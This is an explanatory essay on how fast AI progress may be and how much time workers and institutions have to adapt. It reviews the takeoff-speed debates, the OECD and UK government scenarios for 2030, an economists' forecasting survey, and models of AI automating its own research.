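# Fast and slow AI progress, and how much time society has to adapt

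## What do "fast" and "slow" AI progress mean, and what is adaptation time?

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which AI systems gain abilities and take over work that people used to do. Researchers disagree about how fast progress will be in the coming years and whether fast progress is good. Much of the second dispute is about how much time society needs to adapt. Workers need time to learn new trades, firms to reorganise and parliaments to write laws, so a change that a country could absorb over thirty years might do real damage if it came in five. Economists have debated this question about machines since the early nineteenth century, and AI researchers took it up in the 2000s under the name "takeoff". The two groups use "fast" and "slow" for very different lengths of time.

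### Three speeds

Someone who says that AI is moving fast may mean the speed of capabilities, adoption or response. The speed of capabilities is how quickly the best AI systems become able to do more, whether or not anyone uses them that way. The speed of adoption is how quickly firms, households and governments take up AI in actual work. The speed of response is how quickly people and institutions adjust once the change reaches them.

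Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, separated the first two in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). His "capabilities takeoff" runs from significantly capable AI to billions of copies of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can. His "impact takeoff" runs from AI that matters to the world to AI that transforms it on the scale of the industrial revolution. For either takeoff, a month would be fast and many decades would be slow.

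AI's impact can grow more slowly or more quickly than its capabilities. It grows slowly if capabilities rise quickly but regulation and safety concerns keep AI out of the economy, and those barriers fall over decades. It can grow more quickly than capabilities if, for instance, firms need less time to adopt more advanced systems. Davidson thinks impact is probably more important than capabilities and harder to forecast.

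Vaccines are an example of the gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI will take off abruptly, said in a debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time. Designing one in an hour instead would change almost nothing for patients.

Adoption also differs from place to place at the same level of capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. In some countries that is over half the population, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below a tenth. (A weekly user need not have changed how any firm works, so even these figures may flatter adoption in the sense that matters for jobs.)

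Forecasters have given less attention to response than to the other two. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI sharply accelerates research, societies will have to settle questions such as the rights of digital beings far faster than their institutions were built to work, with no time for slow trial and error.

### Speed, starting date and endpoint

Two hypothetical economies each have 100 million jobs. Both start automating in 2030 and stop when AI does half the work, which happens in 2035 in the first economy and in 2060 in the second. Displacement is the loss of a job or of paid tasks because AI now does the work. If every automated job displaces one worker, the first economy displaces 10 million people a year and the second about 1.7 million. If each economy can move three million displaced workers a year into new jobs (its retraining capacity), only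 the second can keep up.

If the first economy started in 2045 instead, it would still displace 10 million people a year. If it started in 2030 but stopped when AI did a tenth of the work, five years of automation would displace 2 million people a year, not much more than if AI took thirty years to reach half the work. So a labour ministry can't work out how many people will need help in a given year from a forecast that "AI will automate most work", which gives only an endpoint, or that "AGI will arrive in 2030", which gives only a date.

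Mixing these up hides a good deal of disagreement. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra's essay on Planned Obsolescence, argues that many people who aren't very worried about AI have come to expect AGI soon, but think it will change the physical world very slowly. Some of them think AI will just keep growth in the richest economies at 2% a year for a while longer. Their AGI timelines match those of people who expect AGI to transform the world within a few years of its arrival, but the two groups agree on little else.

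In practice, date and speed are probably linked, though it isn't obvious which way. Davidson notes that if the requirements for training AGI are held fixed, a faster takeoff implies later AGI, because the weaker systems that come before it do less to speed up research. Planned Obsolescence observes that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect it to start later. These claims are compatible because Davidson's changes one assumption while holding another fixed, whereas the other compares people's whole outlooks. Anyone who infers speed from date, or date from speed, should say which comparison they are making.

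AI capabilities can plateau, keep improving at roughly the recent rate, or accelerate. In a plateau, the capabilities of the best systems stop rising, or nearly stop. In an acceleration, they rise at an increasing rate, usually because AI speeds up AI research. Bengio and colleagues consider all three paths plausible between now and 2030, and published sets of scenarios mostly divide the future in similar ways.

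A low-cost economy is one in which AI and robots have made most of the goods and services they can produce very cheap. The transition period is the years between the first large-scale displacement of workers and the arrival of that economy. This period matters because people can lose their wages to AI before AI has made their food, rent or medical care cheap. It is not obvious whether a short or a long transition hurts them more, since a long one gives them more time to adjust but also makes them wait longer for low prices.

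### When is there enough time?

Adaptation time is the time between a usable warning of a change and the point at which its harm arrives. Response time is the time a worker, firm or institution needs to adjust. People can avoid the harm when

adaptation time > response time.

This is a modest claim. Someone with enough time can still waste it, and someone without enough may still soften the blow.

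In a hypothetical example, a worker needs two years to retrain, and a law extending unemployment insurance to people in her position takes five years to pass. AI takes over her occupation completely, over five years in one economy and thirty in another. She and the legislators have a usable warning once AI does a tenth of the work, and she loses her job once it does six tenths. If AI's share rises steadily, the time between the warning and the job loss, which is the adaptation time, is half the whole span.

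The shape of the path matters too. Suppose instead that AI's share starts at 1% and grows by a constant percentage each year until it reaches 100%. The warning at 10% then comes halfway through the span, and the rise from 10% to 60% takes only about 39% of it.

| Path of automation | Adaptation time | Worker (needs 2 years) | Law (needs 5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, steady | 2.5 years | 6 months to spare | 2.5 years late |
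| 5 years, accelerating | 1.9 years | about 3 weeks late | about 3 years late |
| 30 years, steady | 15 years | 13 years to spare | 10 years to spare |
| 30 years, accelerating | 11.7 years | 9.7 years to spare | 6.7 years to spare |

On the steady five-year path, the worker has time to change trades, but the law doesn't change in time, so she does it without the insurance that was meant to support her. Different parts of society adapt at different speeds, and the quick parts often rely on the slow ones, so it makes little sense to ask whether society as a whole has time to adapt.

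The example assumes a clearer warning than people are likely to get. Real workers are not notified when AI reaches a tenth of their tasks, and legislators may want stronger evidence before they act. If everyone waits until AI does three tenths of the work, the steady five-year path leaves a year and a half, and the worker misses her deadline too. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's side of this problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. Waiting also uses up adaptation time, so a later start to the change helps only those who accept a forecast as a usable warning and start adapting before the change begins.

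Whether the speed of capability progress or the speed of adoption limits the time to adapt depends on the harm. A worker loses her job when her employer adopts AI, so slow adoption gives her more time even if capabilities are advancing quickly. An attack on a power grid with a new AI tool requires only one attacker who has it, so low adoption elsewhere in the economy gives the grid's operators no extra time.

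### The economists' question

David Ricardo had believed that machinery benefited every class, but in the chapter on machinery in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (first published in 1817), he changed his mind about the labourers. He imagined a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages and then puts half his men to building a machine. The next year his capital is worth as much as before, but much of it is tied up in the machine. After taking his usual profit, he has only £5,500 left to employ people, £7,500 less than before, and the labourers whom that money used to support are out of work.

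Near the end of the chapter, Ricardo took some of this back. To make the principle clear, he had supposed that the machinery is discovered suddenly and widely used at once. But he wrote that "these discoveries are gradual", and that they mostly affect where new savings go rather than pulling existing capital out of wages. So the case in which machinery does harm depends partly on the assumption of sudden change, which Ricardo did not think described the England he lived in.

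A century later, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) described technological unemployment as the result of people finding ways to economise on labour faster than they find new uses for it. This definition compares two rates, much as the adaptation inequality compares two lengths of time. Keynes thought the "very rapidity" of change was doing harm at the time, but he expected the trouble to pass and called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment".

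Economists used the word "take-off" before AI researchers did. In *The Take-off into Self-sustained Growth* (reprinted in 1971), Rostow used it for the interval in which a society transforms itself so that later growth is more or less automatic. He called this interval "relatively brief" and put it at two or three decades.

### The takeoff debate

The argument over the speed of AI progress began with a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the agricultural or industrial revolutions, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to leave humans behind very quickly.

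Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate its standard categories. The question was how long it would take to get from a machine of human-level intelligence to one that is radically superintelligent. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom called the takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. He wrote the rate of improvement as a fraction:

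rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise steeply once the AI itself supplied most of it, and thought recalcitrance would probably fall, so he judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely. The guide's writer was not persuaded, and thought the weakest part of the argument was how an AI project gets to the point where it mainly drives its own improvement.

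Once people were considering takeoffs that lasted minutes, a few years began to look slow. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, then writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, called a takeoff slow if it took years or decades, and fast if it took months, weeks or days. They preferred a slow takeoff, largely because it would allow more adaptation time. Researchers would get a clearer view of the systems they had to make safe, and concern would have time to spread beyond specialists.

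Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, measured takeoff by world output instead of the machine's intelligence. He defined a takeoff as slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He argued that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version that will already change the world a great deal.

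Christiano's "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with a fast one. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while world output has recently grown by around 3% a year. In the historical series that Davidson compiled, which goes back to 5000 BC, the fastest doubling of world output took 15 years and ended in 1977. He picks 20% a year as the growth rate at which he expects humans to be struggling to keep up, so Christiano's slow takeoff includes four years of growth close to that rate.

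Yudkowsky rejected the measure as well as the forecast. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says he expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, because regulation and habit will keep weaker AI from changing the economy's course. If he is right, economic statistics would give no usable warning. Davidson, whose views are much closer to Christiano's, accepts a milder version of this worry, that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* adds another reason the statistics might give little warning, one that doesn't depend on a catastrophe. While the part of the economy that AI drives is small, even rapid growth in it barely shows in the total, so technology that advances slowly can still produce a sudden jump in output at the end.

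By 2023 some of the people who had used the term "slow takeoff" were uneasy with it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* calls it a misnomer and compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The essay reports Davidson's estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it. The estimate is about capabilities. Davidson counts AI as able to do a task if firms could profitably fit it into their work within a year of making that a priority, whether or not they would do so.

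Others call the same few years fast. In *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, the commentator David Shapiro (daveshap) counts a steep rise in AI autonomy over the next three years as a "fast takeoff". He also complains that the term has become useless because it can cover anything from minutes to years.

Economists and AI forecasters mean different things by "slow" because they compare AI progress to different things. Economists compare AI to steam and electricity, which took decades to spread, so they use "slow" to mean decades. AI forecasters picked up the word in a debate where "fast" meant a takeoff over a weekend. An economist who hears that a forecaster expects a slow takeoff may picture Rostow's two or three decades, when the forecaster means Christiano's four-year doubling of the world economy. If a legislature took five years to pass a law and started when that doubling began, the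 law would pass a year after the economy had doubled.

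## What do the published scenarios describe, and how likely are they thought to be?

In the first half of 2026, the OECD (a policy organisation of mostly rich countries) and the British government each published scenarios for AI in 2030. Neither said how likely its scenarios were. A survey of economists, AI experts and forecasters, published between the two, does give probabilities, but it defines its scenarios differently, so its probabilities don't apply directly to the others.

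### The OECD's four paths

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe the OECD's four scenarios for how the best AI systems could develop.

If progress stalls, the best systems of mid-2030 look much like those of 2025. They quickly do a range of tasks that would take a person hours, but they still make things up. People have to write detailed prompts and check the results, yet firms continue to adopt the systems. If progress slows, AI handles well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days, though people still set the tasks and review important decisions.

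If progress continues at its recent rate, AI does many professional tasks that would take a person a month, given only a goal and some limits. It still learns poorly on the job and copes badly with messy real-world situations. If progress accelerates, AI matches or beats people at cognitive work in general, and can revise its plans when circumstances change. Robots can then do complex jobs in many industries, but mostly do them worse than people unless they were built for that particular job.

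To build these paths, Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research, interviewed experts and asked for comments on their analysis. They scored AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. In the stalled path, all nine scores stay the same. In the slow path, four rise by a point: language, social interaction, problem solving and the ability to monitor one's own reasoning.

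They also extrapolated from measurements by METR, a research group that tests how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. For the stalled path, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that horizons would stop at twice their 2025 level, which gives four hours for coding. For the slow path, they assumed that each doubling would take 30% longer than before, which gives two days for coding and more than a month for hard science questions, but only three hours for ordinary computer use.

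Even on a single path, AI reaches different kinds of work at very different times. In the four main paths, abilities keep improving at roughly their present rates relative to one another. Hobbs and colleagues add variations in which those relative rates change. In one, progress slows overall but robots become much more adaptable, which might matter more to a warehouse worker than the overall pace of progress.

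Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities because they think the future of AI is too uncertain. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict progress to 2030, and agreed that the evidence couldn't rule out any of the four scenarios. This is a fair reason, but "plausible" can mean a 5% chance or a 50% one, and a finance ministry would set aside different amounts for unemployment benefits in each case. Readers who see four scenarios without probabilities may also unconsciously assume that each has a 25% chance.

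### The British government's five scenarios

In the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), British officials scored five futures from 1 to 5 on six axes: capability, distribution, security, adoption, labour displacement and cooperation between countries. Distribution covers how many companies and countries compete to build the best AI, and how easily the public can get it.

| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
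|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Accelerated | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The method comes from an earlier set of scenarios, which officials made in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They combined two extremes on each of five axes, which gave 32 combinations, and discarded the inconsistent ones. The experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. For 2026, officials rewrote all the scenarios, added one to balance risks with opportunities, and separated job displacement from AI adoption. They chose the scenarios for variety, so the fact that three of the five score 3 or more for displacement is not evidence that heavy displacement is likely.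 The Government Office for Science treats likelihood as outside its scope. It also assumes that the British government does nothing in response, so that departments can test policies against each scenario.

None of the five British scenarios matches the OECD's stalled path, because even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026, which write nearly all code. A department that used only these scenarios would not test its plans against a plateau.

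The difference may partly reflect the dates of the evidence. The OECD's evidence ends in October 2025, while the Government Office for Science could cite METR's finding that AI had reached a coding horizon of about 12 hours by February 2026. That is three times the four-hour limit in the OECD's stalled path, so the OECD's figure is out of date. Progress could still plateau at a higher level.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, with AI able to do most of the tasks a remote worker could do, but outcomes for workers are very different. In Augmented Growth, custom, law and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most of those tasks. Most firms use AI to produce more rather than to cut staff, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many remote jobs from 2029, only half of the people they replace find new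 work, and unemployment rises to recession levels. The displaced workers spend less, which cancels almost all the growth that AI would have brought. All this happens by 2030, so a worker who began a two-year retraining course when the layoffs started would probably still be on it.

The two slow scenarios differ in a similar way. In Slow Burn, people give AI limited access and autonomy, and it replaces few workers outside the most junior jobs. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but firms can cheaply adapt models that anyone can download and run. Technology, finance and professional firms lay off many junior staff and some middle managers. These workers generally find new jobs, but often at much lower pay.

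Officials wrote these scenarios to be coherent stories, so the scenarios can't show how much job displacement actually depends on factors other than AI capability. They also give no unemployment figures.

### The probabilities

The survey that does give probabilities is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Karger works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Kuusela at the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the survey collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the American public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

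Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% of them finished. The low rate is unsurprising because the survey took eight hours on average, though it paid experts $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger, more European and less widely published than those invited. The researchers had approached a group of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two of them took part. Reweighting the answers by experience and region changed little, but it cannot correct for other differences between economists who are willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts and those who are not.

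Respondents divided their probability among three levels of capability that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
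- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can shrink years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI can use it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Karger and colleagues told respondents to judge what AI could do, whether or not anyone had adopted it.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The other groups' averages were similar, with people in AI companies and policy giving rapid progress 16%, the public 18% and the superforecasters 13%. Individual economists differed from each other much more than the groups did. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

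These probabilities don't match the OECD's paths one to one. Anyone who expected a plateau would have had to choose slow progress, so the 39% covers both a stall and substantial further improvement. The moderate scenario, with its five-day software jobs, falls between the OECD's slow and continuing paths. The rapid scenario is closest to acceleration, but it assumes more capable robots than the OECD does. Respondents who expected brilliant AI scientists but clumsy robots had to choose the scenario that fitted best overall, so 14% may underestimate the chance that AI surpasses people at cognitive work alone.

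### What the economists expect

Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of the American economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario in turn had come true. The table gives the economists' median answers for 2050. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Recent figure | 2050, all things considered | If slow | If moderate | If rapid | Middle half of answers, if rapid |
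|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 3.0% to 4.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 50% to 60% |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75.0% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 74% to 82% |

Even the figures in the rapid column have precedents. The American economy grew by an average of about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, labor force participation was this low before women entered the workforce in large numbers, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the wealth in the late 1930s. People in AI companies and policy expected more growth, at a median of 5.3% a year in 2050 under rapid progress. That is still far below the 19% or so in Christiano's "slow" takeoff. The economists expected so little growth mainly because firms took decades to make full use of electricity, cars and personal computers.

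The economists were much less certain than the medians suggest, especially about outcomes under rapid progress. When Karger and colleagues pooled the full range of outcomes the economists thought possible, about a seventh of the probability under rapid progress lay below 45% participation in 2050. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives roughly a 2% chance that rapid progress occurs and participation is below 45%.

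AI accounts for only part of the fall in participation, because the population is also ageing. Karger and colleagues estimated AI's part by comparing the rapid and slow scenarios, which differ by 4.2 percentage points in 2050. That is about 11 million people in today's population, which they round down to 10 million. The estimate may understate AI's total effect, because it assumes AI has no effect on participation in the slow scenario.

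The economists' answers for 2030 suggest that much of this would happen early. At the start of that year they expected participation of 61.5% after slow progress and 59.3% after rapid progress. That 2.2-point gap is more than half the gap in 2050. In today's population, it means about 6 million fewer people in the labour force within roughly four years, or about 1.5 million a year, followed by a further loss of about 5 million over the next twenty, or about 270,000 a year. Subtracting one median from another is crude, and few of the economists can have had this exact path in mind. Still, if their answers are roughly right, "10 million lost jobs by 2050" is misleading because it sounds as if the country would have 25 years to adjust.

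The economists didn't expect many of these people to be counted as unemployed. Their median forecast for unemployment under rapid progress was 6% in both 2030 and 2050, so they mostly expected people to stop looking for work. In the British Take-Off scenario, unemployment rises above recession levels. This doesn't contradict the economists' forecast, because the two concern different countries and British officials wrote their scenario to put policies under strain. But anyone who watches only the unemployment rate could miss the kind of loss the economists had in mind.

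### Would retraining help?

Respondents also estimated the effects of six policies. One would give displaced workers in high-risk industries up to $25,000 a year for up to two years, to spend on training, career advice and moving costs. A small payroll tax would pay for it. The median economist thought this would raise participation in 2030 by half a percentage point and annual growth by 0.1 points, with roughly double both effects under rapid progress.

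A full percentage point of labour force participation is about 2.7 million people, a little under half of the 6 million that separate the slow and rapid scenarios in 2030. So the economists thought retraining would help a good deal but leave most of the gap. These are guesses about a programme that doesn't exist, and some of the economists doubted that retraining could keep up if AI advanced faster than people could learn new work.

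Retraining was the economists' favourite policy, with 72% in support. They expected a federal job guarantee to raise labour force participation more, but only 14% wanted one, compared with 57% of the public. They thought a basic income of $1,000 a month would lower participation by two percentage points. They expected longer and more generous unemployment insurance to change neither growth nor participation, but 62% supported it, some because it would make people's lives more stable regardless of its effect on either. They thought a large federal programme to speed up AI research would have the biggest effect on growth, and 56% supported it. They expected a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI to improve neither growth nor participation.

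The median economist gave each of these policies at most a 15% chance of becoming law by the end of 2026. If most of the early losses came before 2030, a retraining programme that started late and took two years per worker would fail to help many of the people it was meant for.

### What do the forecasters disagree about?

Two economists might forecast different growth because one expects AI to advance faster, or because they disagree about what equally capable AI would do to the economy. In 2025, Tom Cunningham reviewed forecasts of AI and growth and concluded that forecasters disagreed mainly about how fast AI would advance. Karger and colleagues found that they disagreed mainly about the economic effects of equally capable AI.

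They began with the full range of outcomes that each economist thought possible, and pooled these ranges. They then split the variance of the pooled forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread, into four parts. For growth in 2030, the shares were:

| | About what happens to growth in a given scenario | About which scenario comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 78.7% | 4.9% |
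| Disagreement between economists | 16.1% | 0.3% |

The two kinds of disagreement together account for about a sixth of the total variance, and nearly all of that is disagreement about the economy. The finding holds, but it is easy to overstate, because much more of the variance comes from the economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. They disagreed more about participation in 2050, where 39.7% of the variance came from disagreement about effects and only 0.2% from disagreement about which scenario would come true.

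The survey's design may explain part of this. As Karger and colleagues acknowledge, two people could both assume the rapid scenario and imagine AI of quite different ability. The calculation would then count a disagreement about AI as one about economics. It also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, although the economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress was. This second problem is probably too small to reverse the result. Based on the median answers, an economist who moved all her probability from slow to moderate progress would raise her forecast for growth in 2030 by only 0.6 percentage points.

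A more serious limit is that the economists mostly expected even rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. If that's right, disagreement about the speed of AI can't matter much for growth, whatever odds each economist gives rapid progress. The speed of progress would matter far more to someone who expected advanced AI to make the economy grow by 20% a year, but the sample contained few such people.

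The scenarios also stop at 2030, while many of the forecasts are for 2050. After reaching the rapid scenario's abilities, AI could level off for twenty years or keep accelerating, and the survey didn't specify which to assume. An economist who forecast 60% participation in 2050 and one who forecast 50% may have imagined different kinds of AI in the 2040s. This might be one reason disagreement about "effects" makes up a larger share of the variance in 2050. The scenarios also don't specify when AI reaches those abilities before 2030. A country would have three years less to prepare if AI reached them in 2027 instead of 2030, but both cases would count as the rapid scenario.

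The 14% may be too low. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Karger and colleagues also report that respondents to another of the Institute's surveys, from February 2026, gave rapid progress a higher probability, though their economic forecasts were much the same. If the true chance were 28%, the economists' median answers imply that expected annual growth in 2050 would be only about 0.15 percentage points higher, but the chance of rapid progress followed by participation below 45% would double, from about 2% to about 4%.

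## What would make progress level off or accelerate, and what does the evidence show?

AI systems have improved for two main reasons. Companies train them with more computing power every year, and researchers find better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. For progress to level off, both would have to slow down a lot. Progress would accelerate if AI did enough of the research that each new system sped up work on the next.

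### Limits on computing power, data and reliability

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while algorithms have improved about threefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests of AI. If a threefold improvement in algorithms raises the score as much as tripling computing power, algorithms add about 7 points a year and computing power adds 9 or 10.

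On these figures, if computing power stopped growing, the index would still rise at a little under half its present speed. That may be optimistic, because Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. New algorithms might then help less and less until companies had more computing power.

Every further 15 points takes ten times as much computing power as the last 15 did, so steady progress becomes very expensive unless chips get cheaper just as fast. So far, companies have been able to pay for it. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to when he wrote. But investors still fund much of the companies' spending, and revenue can't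 grow this fast for very long. If a company's revenue grew fivefold a year from $100 billion, it would equal about half of the world's output after four years.

Power and land may run short sooner than money. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, and the chips need electricity and buildings. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Progress could also level off without reaching a technical limit if companies chose to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes they will.

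Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of data will slow progress. Some think most of what is counted as algorithmic progress really comes from better data, and developers can filter the internet for good text only once. Others think better algorithms let AI learn more from the same data. Developers can also create new practice problems for AI, but this works best when a computer can check the answer. It is much harder for a skill like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. A shortage of data might therefore hold back AI's judgement while its coding and mathematics kept improving.

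Long tasks are also difficult because mistakes add up. Suppose an AI agent has the same chance of ruining its work in every hour, and finishes a 40-hour task half the time. It would finish a 13-hour task 80% of the time, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 35 minutes. Real agents can catch some of their own mistakes, so this is only an illustration. Still, an employer who can't check everything cares about the 99% figure, and may see little improvement until AI makes far fewer mistakes per hour.

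### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the AI research, and call its capability A. More capable AI does research faster. On the other hand, it has already used up the easier ideas, so the next improvement is harder to find. A simple model combines both effects in one number, φ:

growth rate of A = k × A^φ,

where k is a constant. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(−φ) times as long as the one before. If φ is zero, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. If φ is positive, doublings get shorter, and if it is negative, they get longer.

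The table starts from a first doubling of four months, which is about how long METR's time horizons have recently taken to double.

| φ | Change from one doubling to the next | Length of tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 1.1 months | 23 months |
| 0 | None | 4 months | 40 months |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 14 months | 81 months |

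A law that took five years to pass would arrive about three years after the thousandfold gain on the first path, and almost two years before it on the last. The two paths differ by only 0.4 in φ, and nobody can measure φ anywhere near that precisely.

With φ at 0.2, all the doublings after the first fit into about 27 months, so capability becomes infinite about 31 months from the start. This can't happen in reality, so something the model leaves out must eventually slow progress. The most important omissions are computing power and the time experiments take. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If researchers spend half of each project waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking would only double their speed. Smarter researchers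 might need fewer experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an attempt to measure this that was inconclusive.

The model could also underestimate progress, because it leaves out the extra computing power that companies can buy when better AI brings in more revenue. φ could also change. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits overall progress. For example, if a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, AI can at most double the program's efficiency.

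They also show that progress can feed itself without AI doing all the research, and that full automation wouldn't guarantee that it does. That depends on whether a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate at which new improvements arrive by more than 1%, with everything else held fixed. In the simple model, this happens exactly when φ is above zero.

To see if AI is near that point, they multiply three quantities:

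- **How much algorithms improve when research effort grows.** They put this at 1, because algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- **How much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable.** Nobody has measured this well.
- **How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.** They put this at 6.5, based on how the ECI rises with computing power.

If the product is greater than 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. That would require the second quantity to be above 0.15, so each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

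Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in engineers' productivity has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. On this estimate, the feedback is a little under 60% as strong as it would need to be.

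The true figure for that period is probably lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI helps Anthropic as much as having its employees work four times faster would. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became more useful, so the latest systems may add more per point than the early ones did. In a METR (2026) note, two of the economists behind the calculation call it "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

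### How far AI had come by late 2026

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about ten times the four-hour limit in the OECD's scenario in which progress stalls, so if progress levelled off now, it would do so well above that limit.

Faisal reports that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can quickly multiply its spending on a small budget item, but not its whole budget. The November figures show no sign of this slowdown, though the period covered by the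 prediction has a year left.

The horizons have become harder to interpret. In May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its staff added much longer tasks for the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), but they had to estimate how long people would need for these. An error in those estimates would change the apparent trend even if AI had kept improving at the same rate.

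Time horizons also provide little evidence about models' judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Progress looks steadier on the ECI, where the best released models sped up in 2024 and have neither levelled off nor clearly accelerated again since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose by 17 points, or about 16 a year.

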